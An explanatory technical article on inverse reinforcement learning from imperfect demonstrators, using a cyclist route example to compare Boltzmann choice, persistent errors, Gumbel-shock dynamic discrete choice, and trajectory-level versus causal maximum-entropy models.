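# Inferring rewards from whole trajectories of imperfect demonstrators

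## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and why imperfect demonstrators are a problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers have used it to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest real-world application so far. A team fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the model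 improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Demonstrators are the people or agents who supply the behaviour. Early work assumed that they acted optimally. Real demonstrators get lost, hurry, forget and plan badly, so a researcher who has only a record of their behaviour must decide which parts express a preference and which are errors.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a problem that involves a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

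In this example, a cyclist rides from home to the office, where the trip ends. At home she can choose the road, which takes her straight to the office for a reward of 8, or the river, which takes her to the river path for a reward of 0. On the river path, her only action is to ride on to the office for a reward of 10. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, here home, river, river path, ride on, office. Its discounted return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay, so the river trajectory returns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the road trajectory returns 8. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally afterwards. At home, the river has a value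 of 9 and the road 8, so a perfect planner always takes the river.

### The inverse problem

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: given observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, extract the reward function. They began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

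$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0,$$

where $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the policy, so the condition is that swapping in action $a$ for one step never leads somewhere better on average. These are linear inequalities, and the reward functions that satisfy them make up the feasible reward set.

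If the cyclist always takes the river, we can infer only that $r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 \ge r_0$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two river legs and $r_0$ is the reward of the road. Observing more flawless rides doesn't narrow down the rewards any further.

Imitation learning copies the demonstrator's behaviour instead of inferring the reward behind it. It trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, and doesn't need to assume that the actions were good. But the model also copies mistakes, and it gives little guidance once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists could not tell from past purchases alone what a lower tax would do. They could compute an answer if they had estimated buyers' preferences. Alignment researchers have a further reason to infer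 preferences, because they want AI systems to pursue what people actually intend. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for imitation it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the true ones, provided they help the copying. When the aim is to learn a person's preferences, inferring the true ones is what matters most.

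### A perfect demonstrator still leaves the reward ambiguous

Four different reward functions make the river optimal for the cyclist:

| Reward function | Road | River, first leg | River, second leg | Return by road | Return by river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 16 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Shaped | 8 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

If the reward is zero everywhere, both routes return 0, so both are optimal. A cyclist who takes the river route every day is then behaving optimally, and Amin and Singh observe that no further experiment can rule out this explanation.

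Doubling every reward doubles both returns, so the river's return is still higher. Amin and Singh regard this as a change of units, like dollars to cents. They treat adding a constant the same way, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, notes that constant shifts are harmless only where the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. The cyclist's trips differ in length. If the reward for every leg falls by 10, the road returns −2 and the river returns −10, so she should switch to the road.

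The last row comes from potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With $\Phi$ equal to 10 at the river path and 0 elsewhere, the first leg pays $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the second pays $10 - 10 = 0$. Whatever the agent gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that other additions to the reward may fail to do so unless one assumes more about the environment.

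Shaping is the harmful ambiguity because it undermines the main reason for wanting a reward function. Suppose the council locks the river path, so that setting off along the river now ends at a locked gate. Under the original rewards, the river is worth 0 and the cyclist takes the road. Under the shaped rewards, she still collects 9 for setting off along the river, so she rides to the gate. The two reward functions agreed on every ride in the data, but they predict different routes now that the path is locked. Rawat and Rust show that this holds in general when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Changing the transition probabilities in a single state is enough for two rewards that fit the same behaviour to be as far apart as their distance measure allows.

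More data from the same environment do not help here, but data from a different one can. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant. This is useful to an experimenter who can collect demonstrations in a second environment, but less so to someone who only has existing trajectories.

### Boltzmann choice and beta

To allow for mistakes, most researchers replace perfect choice with Boltzmann choice:

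$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At beta 0 the cyclist takes each route half the time. She takes the river on 73 per cent of days at beta 1 and 98 per cent at beta 4, and the share approaches 100 per cent as beta grows. Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in this model, which seems right for many human errors, though certainly not all. Economists derive the same formula from models of repeated choice in which the agent sees something the observer does not.

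A demonstrator who errs in this way is more informative than a perfect one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big].$$

A perfect cyclist's choices show only that the river route is at least as good as the road. If she instead takes the river on 73 per cent of days, we can also infer how much better it is, provided we know her beta. We can rule out zero reward too, since she would then choose each route half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that, with beta known, Boltzmann behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in that environment, while optimal behaviour in general determines only which policies are best. Neither kind of behaviour can reveal whether the reward has been shaped, because shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount and so preserves the differences between them. *A Lecture Note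 on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, as a result, no data can remove this ambiguity, however rich.

Having to know beta is a serious limitation. Multiplying every reward by a positive number $k$ also multiplies every $Q$ by $k$, and dividing beta by $k$ then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A cyclist with beta 1 and values of 9 and 8 takes the river as often as one with beta 0.5 and values of 18 and 16. One demonstrator's data therefore determine only the product of beta and the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes this as confusing a highly rational agent playing for low stakes with a highly irrational one playing for high stakes. The paper studies two-player games, but the algebra is the same.

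They address this by fixing the overall size of the reward, requiring its parameter vector to have length 1, and then solving for beta (they work with its inverse, the temperature). When they deliberately assumed the wrong length, by factors from 0.1 to 10, the estimated temperature was off in proportion, but the relative weights of the reward's components were still accurate. The procedure therefore recovers what the demonstrator cares about more and what less, but not how careful she is in absolute terms, because the length of 1 is the researcher's convention.

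A wrong beta is a mild problem for a single Boltzmann demonstrator with unlimited data, because it only rescales the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate prove. The problem is more serious with finite data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in small grid worlds with demonstrators at four levels of beta. The researchers fitted each demonstrator under all four assumed levels, and guessing slightly too low appeared safer than guessing too high. According to the paper, most current Bayesian methods leave the designer to set beta by hand. Similarly, when developers train language models on people's comparisons between answers, the standard approach treats beta as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

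### What happens when every demonstration counts as expert

Suppose the data come from several cyclists who all share the original rewards. If the researcher assumes that every ride was optimal, a single careless trip by road means that both routes must be optimal. Then $r_1 + 0.9\,r_2$ must equal $r_0$ exactly, and the inferred cyclist is indifferent between the routes. In a larger problem, where the demonstrators have together tried every action in every state, the only reward functions consistent with that assumption are those that make all behaviour equally good.

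Maximum-entropy methods avoid this collapse by including the randomness of choice in the model. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of legs ridden by the river, fitting stops when the model's expected feature totals match the average totals across all the demonstrations, from good and bad riders alike. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the gradient in this familiar form.

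Suppose we record a thousand rides each by two cyclists, one with a beta of 4 and the other with a beta of zero. The first takes the river path about 982 times and the second about 500. Pooled, the river's share is 74 per cent, which corresponds to a single cyclist with a beta of about 1.05. That describes neither cyclist, but the inferred preference for the river is still correct. Now suppose a third cyclist takes the road on all thousand of her rides because she wrongly believes the river path is flooded. Adding her rides lowers the river's share to 49.4 per cent. The fitted reward now slightly favours the road, even though all three cyclists are better off taking the river path.

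The third cyclist's rides, taken alone, have at least four explanations. She may like the road more than the others do and value it at 10. She may hold the false belief about the flood. She may be impatient and weight the next leg by 0.5 where the others use 0.9, which makes the river worth 5. Or she may look only one leg ahead and compare 8 with 0. A method that treats her as an expert returns the first explanation because it doesn't allow for false beliefs, greater impatience or shorter planning.

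A model that is wrong about the demonstrator can still fit her behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust point out that one can set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so with beta at 1 the future adds nothing to the value of any action, and the model reproduces the behaviour exactly. This works for any behaviour, however foolish, that gives each action some chance. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator wanted what she did. One could try to learn her planner (the faulty procedure that turns her reward into a policy) together with her reward, but this runs into impossibility theorems that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

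### Noise, bias and bound

An error model is any statement about how behaviour differs from the best behaviour, and what it has to describe depends on where the error comes from.

Some noise consists of step errors, which occur randomly and independently at each action, as when a demonstrator chooses by tossing a coin. These errors average out over enough trajectories. A persistent error occurs once and then lasts for a whole trajectory, or for all of one demonstrator's trajectories, so a longer trajectory does not average it out. Noise may also affect the utility itself, as when an agent competently pursues a random perturbation of an underlying reward function.

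A bias is a systematic departure from the best plan, caused for example by impatience or a false belief that a road is flooded. Demonstrators who share a bias err in the same direction, so adding more of them makes the researcher more confident in the wrong reward. A bound is a limit on planning or attention, and it causes errors only in some problems. For example, a cyclist who plans only one leg ahead can still choose the better of two routes that are each one leg long.

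Changing the problem can sometimes tell these explanations apart. For example, a free breakfast worth 10 at the end of the river path would raise the value of the last leg to 20. The impatient cyclist would then value the river path at 10 and switch to it, while the one who looks only one leg ahead would still compare 8 with 0 and stay on the road. But no size of breakfast would distinguish impatience from a taste for the road, because a patient cyclist who values the road at 14.4 and an impatient one who values it at 8 both switch when the last leg is worth more than 16.

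## Writing down the probability of a whole trajectory

To compare impatience, a preference for the road, and carelessness as explanations of the recorded rides, a researcher needs to know how probable each one makes those rides. Each explanation must be written as a formula that takes a reward function and returns a probability for every possible trajectory. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

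### Step errors and persistent errors

Take a trajectory $\tau$ with states $s_0, \dots, s_T$ and actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$. If the demonstrator makes only step errors, its probability is a product:

$$P(\tau \mid R) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution over starting states, and $\pi_R$ is the policy, errors included, of a demonstrator with reward function $R$. We can multiply the probabilities because, given the current state, her next error is independent of her earlier ones. The transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so they are constant factors when we compare rewards. We can therefore drop them and maximise the product of the policy terms, which Rawat and Rust call the partial likelihood. We still need the transition probabilities to compute the values on which the policy depends.

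A persistent error requires an average. Let $e$ be the hidden error, with distribution $p(e)$. For any given $e$ the trajectory's probability is a product as before, but we don't observe $e$, so we average over it:

$$P(\tau \mid R) = \int p(e)\,\Big[\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_{R,e}(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\,de.$$

If the error lasts through all $n$ of a demonstrator's trajectories, we multiply the trajectories together first and average afterwards:

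$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n \mid R) = \int p(e)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(\tau_j \mid R,e)\,de.$$

The order of multiplying and averaging makes a large difference. Suppose a longer ride has three junctions, and cyclists take the wrong turn 20 per cent of the time at each. If these are step errors, a cyclist gets all three wrong with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. If instead one cyclist in five is holding the map upside down and always turns the wrong way, the probability is 0.2, which is 25 times as high. Data from a single junction can't distinguish the two cases, because the rate of wrong turns there is 20 per cent in both.

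The upside-down map also means that no single policy describes the population. After one wrong turn, the next has probability 1, so the probability of an action depends on the cyclist's earlier actions as well as her current location. A researcher who tabulates choices junction by junction will miss this dependence.

One can estimate the hidden error instead of averaging over it. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator her own deviation from a shared reward function and her own beta. They hold both constant across her trajectories and fit them along with the shared reward. This requires knowing who produced each trajectory. Averaging works without that information, but someone has to choose or estimate a distribution $p(e)$.

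### Placing the errors in this scheme

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines a planner as any function that takes a problem and planning parameters and returns a distribution over trajectories. The parameters may include the utilities, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about how the world works. This definition is broad enough to cover all the errors in the table.

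| Error | What the demonstrator does | Form of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tremble | Takes the best action, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ she picks one at random | Product |
| Boltzmann choice | Takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$ | Product |
| Noisy utility | Pursues $R + e$ instead of $R$ | Product if she draws $e$ afresh at each action, average if she keeps it |
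| Limited planning | Computes values only $h$ steps ahead | Average over $h$, unless we know it |
| False belief | Computes values with the wrong transition probabilities | Average over beliefs, unless we know them |

Trembles and Boltzmann choice are both step errors, but only Boltzmann errors become rarer as the loss from a mistake grows. At beta 1, the cyclist takes the river on 73 per cent of days. A tremble probability of 0.54 produces the same share, since half of the random picks land on the river. If the river's value rises from 9 to 12, the Boltzmann cyclist takes it on 98 per cent of days, while the trembling cyclist still takes it on 73 per cent.

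With a false belief, two sets of transition probabilities enter the calculation. The demonstrator plans with her own, $\hat P$:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s'),$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the value she expects from $s'$ onwards. The next state still comes from the real $P$. Economists call the assumption that the two agree rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one.

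Two rows of the table can give identical formulas. The cyclist who looks one leg ahead compares 8 with 0, and so does one who believes that a flood would turn her back from the river path with nothing. Every trajectory has the same probability under both accounts, so trajectories can't show which error she is making, even when both errors are written down precisely.

Jarrett and colleagues' own model allows for several errors at once. Its agent maximises expected reward minus separate penalties for the complexity of her decisions, her picture of the environment and the way she updates her beliefs. They point out that any such definition assumes the planner's problem has a single best answer. Boltzmann choice satisfies this assumption, but a perfect planner who faces a tie does not, because the reward doesn't determine how she breaks it.

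### Why Gumbel shocks give Boltzmann choice

So far Boltzmann choice has been a convenient formula for careless action. One can also derive it from an agent who makes no mistakes at all. Suppose that each morning the cyclist's liking for each route shifts a little, with the weather or her mood, and that she then picks whichever route is better that day. She sees the shifts and we don't. Her utility for option $a$ is $Q_a + \epsilon_a$, where the shocks $\epsilon_a$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type 1 extreme-value distribution:

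$$F(x) = \Pr(\epsilon_a \le x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-\beta x}\big).$$

A larger beta means smaller shocks. She chooses $a$ when $\epsilon_b \le \epsilon_a + Q_a - Q_b$ for every other option $b$. Fix $\epsilon_a = x$, multiply the probabilities of these independent events, and average over $x$, writing $f$ for the density of $F$:

$$\Pr(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(x)\prod_{b\neq a} F(x + Q_a - Q_b)\,dx.$$

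Now substitute $u = e^{-\beta x}$. Each factor in the product becomes $\exp\!\big(-u\,e^{\beta(Q_b-Q_a)}\big)$, and $f(x)\,dx$ becomes $e^{-u}\,du$ once we reverse the limits. All the exponents are multiples of $u$, so they add up:

$$\Pr(a) = \int_0^\infty \exp\!\Big(-u\Big[1+\sum_{b\ne a} e^{\beta(Q_b-Q_a)}\Big]\Big)du = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{b\neq a} e^{\beta(Q_b-Q_a)}} = \frac{e^{\beta Q_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_b}}.$$

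This is exactly Boltzmann choice, so noisy utility and noisy action are the same model for a single choice. No number of one-off choices from the same set of options can tell them apart. This result depends on the distribution of the shocks. Normally distributed shocks would give similar curves but no simple formula, and Rawat and Rust note that they require considerably more computation.

The two readings can still call for opposite advice. Centre the shocks so that they average zero, which moves every option equally and changes no choice. At beta 1, the cyclist with shifting tastes enjoys an average of

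$$\log(e^9 + e^8) \approx 9.31,$$

because on the days when she takes the road, she has a good reason to. The careless cyclist makes the same choices but gets only $0.731 \times 9 + 0.269 \times 8 \approx 8.73$. A navigation app that always sent its user along the river would give either of them 9. It would help the careless cyclist and harm the other one, and their records of past rides are indistinguishable.

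The gap between 9.31 and 8.73 is 0.58, which is the entropy of her choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. Rawat and Rust show that in general the gap is the entropy divided by beta, and that it equals the average of the part of utility that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. Machine-learning researchers usually add the same term to the reward directly, as if agents liked to randomise. Rawat and Rust find this puzzling as economics, since it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of her own policy. They mention one alternative, by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures what the agent gives up to learn about the options. But it covers only a single choice, and extending it to a sequence would mean tracking what the agent has learned so far.

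### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists reached these formulas well before machine-learning researchers. In 1973, Daniel McFadden used random utilities to model single choices, and in 1987 John Rust extended the approach to agents who choose repeatedly and plan ahead. The resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice.

The extension requires one more step. A cyclist who knows that she will see fresh shocks at the next junction, and will pick the better option there, should count that freedom as part of the junction's value. Averaging the best option over the shocks gives

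$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

These are the soft Bellman equations. They replace the maximum over actions in ordinary planning with a smooth version that is always slightly larger. The agent again takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, but $Q$ is now the soft value.

The trajectory's probability remains a product only if, given the current state, today's shocks do not depend on yesterday's. Rawat and Rust call this conditional independence and regard it as a restrictive assumption that economists make largely to keep the computation manageable. If each cyclist instead draws her shocks once and keeps them, 73 per cent of cyclists ride by the river every morning and 27 per cent never do. The product formula then fails, and the researcher has to average over the hidden shocks.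 Methods exist for shocks that are correlated over time, including simulations that draw the hidden shocks together with the unknown parameters, but Rawat and Rust describe the likelihood calculations as still burdensome. So although noisy utility and noisy action are equivalent for one choice, a researcher who observes a sequence of choices by the same person can sometimes tell a lasting taste from a passing one.

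Boltzmann choice also has two versions when there is more than one step, depending on whether $Q$ is the ordinary value or the soft one. An early Bayesian method (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used the ordinary value, so its demonstrator errs at every step but plans as though she will never err again. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good paths from A to B. One leaves A on its own, while the other two share a first leg and then fork. With ordinary values, the two first legs are equally good, so the lone path has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two have 25 per cent each. With soft values, the fork adds $(\log 2)/\beta$ to the value of the shared leg, which makes that leg twice as likely as the lone path, so each of the three paths has a probability of one third.

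Ziebart and colleagues treat the 50–25–25 split as a defect, known as label bias, because paths with equal rewards should be equally probable. Label bias also means that the best path may not be the most likely one. But equal thirds can be wrong too. Suppose the two forked paths pass on either side of the same hedge. Hardly anyone would say that planting the hedge should raise the share of cyclists going that way from a half to two thirds. Economists call this the red-bus, blue-bus problem. It arises because the Gumbel derivation assumes independent shocks, whereas a cyclist who likes one side of the hedge on a given morning will like the other side too.

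### The trajectory-level model

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues started from whole trajectories, without modeling shocks or slips. Let the reward again be a weighted sum of features, $R(\tau) = \theta \cdot f(\tau)$, where $f(\tau)$ holds the trajectory's feature totals. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrations' average totals. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most unpredictable of them, on the grounds that any other would express a preference the data don't support.

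For a world without chance, we maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to the feature averages and to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0,$$

where $\theta$ and $\lambda$ are the multipliers on the two constraints. So $\log P(\tau)$ equals $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ plus a constant. The multipliers on the features turn out to be the reward weights. Writing beta separately from the reward, we get

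$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}.$$

This is Boltzmann choice over entire trajectories, as if the demonstrator compared all possible rides before setting out. The derivation is an argument about what an observer should assume, and it doesn't explain how a person comes to make a mistake. It describes the demonstrator only if we can connect it to a model of how the demonstrator chooses, such as the cyclist with Gumbel shocks.

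### The step-by-step model

Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed what the method maximises. An agent in an uncertain world learns what happens next only after acting, so her choice at step $t$ can depend on the past but not on future states. They therefore maximise the causal entropy, which counts the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows at the time:

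$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t} \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The solution is the soft Bellman recursion, worked backwards from the last step. The step-by-step model therefore has the same mathematical form as dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks, although it was derived from information theory. Among all models that match the demonstrated features, it provably has the smallest worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

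They tested the method on a simulated helicopter trying to hover. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions, and then inferred a cost function (a negative reward) from them. When scored on the original costs, the controller that was optimal for the inferred costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. A rival method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal by a clear margin, did poorly because no cost function made these noisy trajectories optimal. But the noise was added to each action separately, as the model assumes, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles persistent errors.

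### Why the two models agree in a world without chance

If the environment is deterministic, the horizon is finite and there is no discounting, each trajectory has the same probability under both models. Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove this in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using a telescoping sum.

Let $V_t(s)$ be the soft value of state $s$ at step $t$, with $V_T = 0$ at the end. The soft Bellman equations give the policy

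$$\pi_t(a\mid s) = e^{\beta[Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)]}.$$

Because each action leads to one known state, $Q_t(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$. For a trajectory from a fixed start, the log probability is then

$$\log P(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[R(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)\big].$$

Every soft value except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After cancelling, we have

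$$\log P(\tau) = \beta R(\tau) + \beta V_T(s_T) - \beta V_0(s_0) = \beta R(\tau) - \beta V_0(s_0).$$

So $P(\tau)$ is $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$ divided by a number that is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities sum to one, that number must be $Z$, which gives the trajectory-level model. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the same equivalence for deterministic problems.

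The cancellation fails if the agent discounts, because $\gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ no longer offsets the next term's $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$. Suppose the cyclist's river path forks into two equally good final legs, each worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and beta 1. The trajectory-level model, applied to discounted returns, counts two river rides at full weight and puts 84.5 per cent of rides on the river. The step-by-step model also discounts the benefit of the fork and gives 83.5 per cent. Gleave and Toyer restore the cancellation by raising each action's probability to the power $\gamma^t$, but acknowledge that the result is no longer a proper probability distribution.

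The equivalence changes how we should read the best-known experiment with the trajectory-level model. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and modelled the road network as deterministic. They fitted their model to a fifth of the usable trips, kept 7,403 for testing, and compared it with Boltzmann choice based on ordinary values. Because the network is deterministic, this comparison tests soft values against ordinary ones. The most likely route under the soft model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.3 per cent for the ordinary model. The gain in average log probability was larger, from −7.91 to −6.85, which means that the soft model made a typical trip nearly three times as probable. This is good evidence that soft values help predict drivers' routes, but we can't use it to choose between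 planning step by step and comparing whole routes, because the two are the same model on these roads.

### How chance separates them

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option gives a reward of 0. The risky option gives +3 or −3 with equal probability, and beta is 1.

In the step-by-step model, the risky option is worth its average, $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (-3) = 0$. The safe option is worth the same, so the agent picks the risky one 50 per cent of the time.

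For the trajectory-level model, Ziebart and colleagues proposed a practical approximation, which multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\beta R(\tau)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

There are three trajectories. The safe one has weight $e^0 = 1$, the win has weight $\tfrac12 e^{3} \approx 10.04$, and the loss has weight $\tfrac12 e^{-3} \approx 0.02$. The risky option has probability $10.07/11.07$, or 91 per cent.

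The approximation assumes that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. The 2008 paper also gives an exact version, which the researchers considered intractable in general. The exact version fixes the outcome of every possible action in advance, applies the deterministic model to each case, and averages the results. Under this version, the agent takes the gamble 95 per cent of the time if the gamble is going to win and 5 per cent of the time if it is going to lose.

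| Model | Safe | Risky and wins | Risky and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Trajectory-level, practical approximation | 9.0% | 90.7% | 0.2% |
| Trajectory-level, exact version | 50% | 47.6% | 2.4% |

The exact version also picks the risky option half the time, but only because the payoffs are symmetric. Of the agents who gamble, 95 per cent win on a fair coin, as though they could foresee the result. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey raised this objection in 2010 to methods that treat future states as known in advance.

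The practical approximation is further from anything an agent could do. It gives winning a probability of 90.7 per cent, although an agent that always gambled would win only half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that the model gives a lucky outcome a fixed penalty, the logarithm of its probability, which a large enough reward always outweighs. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) notes that the best distribution over whole paths may not split into a policy and the real transition probabilities.

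We can also see the problem in the value that the approximation implicitly gives to a gamble. In place of the average payoff it uses

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big],$$

where $r$ is the payoff. This is never below the average and exceeds it whenever the payoff is uncertain. For the ±3 gamble it is 2.31 at beta 1 and 2.83 at beta 4, and it approaches 3 as beta grows. So the more reliable we assume the demonstrator to be, the more eagerly the model expects her to gamble, when a perfectly reliable one would simply be indifferent. In terms of entropy, the uncertainty of a trajectory is the causal entropy of the actions plus the uncertainty of the transitions, and the second part works as a reward for entering unpredictable situations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls it "bonus entropy".

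Gleave and Toyer give a starker example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A long path always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half of the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. At beta 1 and without discounting, the approximation predicts that a third of agents will take the shortcut. In the step-by-step model, the shortcut is 50.5 worse on average, so practically nobody takes it. Real people do sometimes seek risks, but a researcher should find that in the data. If she fits the trajectory-level approximation to a risk-neutral demonstrator, it will underestimate how much that demonstrator values the outcomes of gambles.

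The older form is still in use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics text from August 2026, presents the trajectory-level model with transition factors for stochastic environments. This model has a practical advantage in complex settings such as simulated robots, where nobody can write down the transition probabilities that the soft Bellman equations need. Gleave and Toyer explain that guided cost learning, a widely used method that estimates $Z$ from sampled trajectories, relies on the trajectory-level model and so has a sound basis only in deterministic environments.

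## Learning from agents whose utilities are noisy

With Gumbel shocks, the cyclist's tastes change from one morning to the next. Tastes can also differ between people in ways that last. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study agents who share an underlying reward function but each pursue a slightly different version of it. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $R_w(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The shared weight vector is $w^*$, and agent $i$ has her own weights

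$$w_i = w^* + \eta_i,$$

where the noise vectors $\eta_i$ are independent draws from one distribution. This is a persistent error, and each agent acts optimally for her own weights throughout the trajectory. The researcher sees one trajectory from each agent and wants a policy that earns a high return under $w^*$.

The model fits a view that Noothigattu and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. Competent speakers know the rules of their language but break them when tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow only approximately. If so, a method that filters out individual deviations could learn a society's values. The researchers warn in their ethics statement that this works badly if the group's values are not centred on a reasonable moral system.

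Operations researchers make a similar distinction between noisy goals and noisy actions. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, infer the objective behind recorded decisions under either assumption. In their examples, a person who optimises a perturbed objective always chooses a point on the boundary of the feasible set, whereas noise added to the decision itself can move it anywhere, even outside that set. They prove that, under standard identifiability conditions, their estimate converges to the true weights as more decisions are observed.

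### Why matching features matches the return

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted feature totals that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations $\mu$ therefore have the same expected return for any weights $w$.

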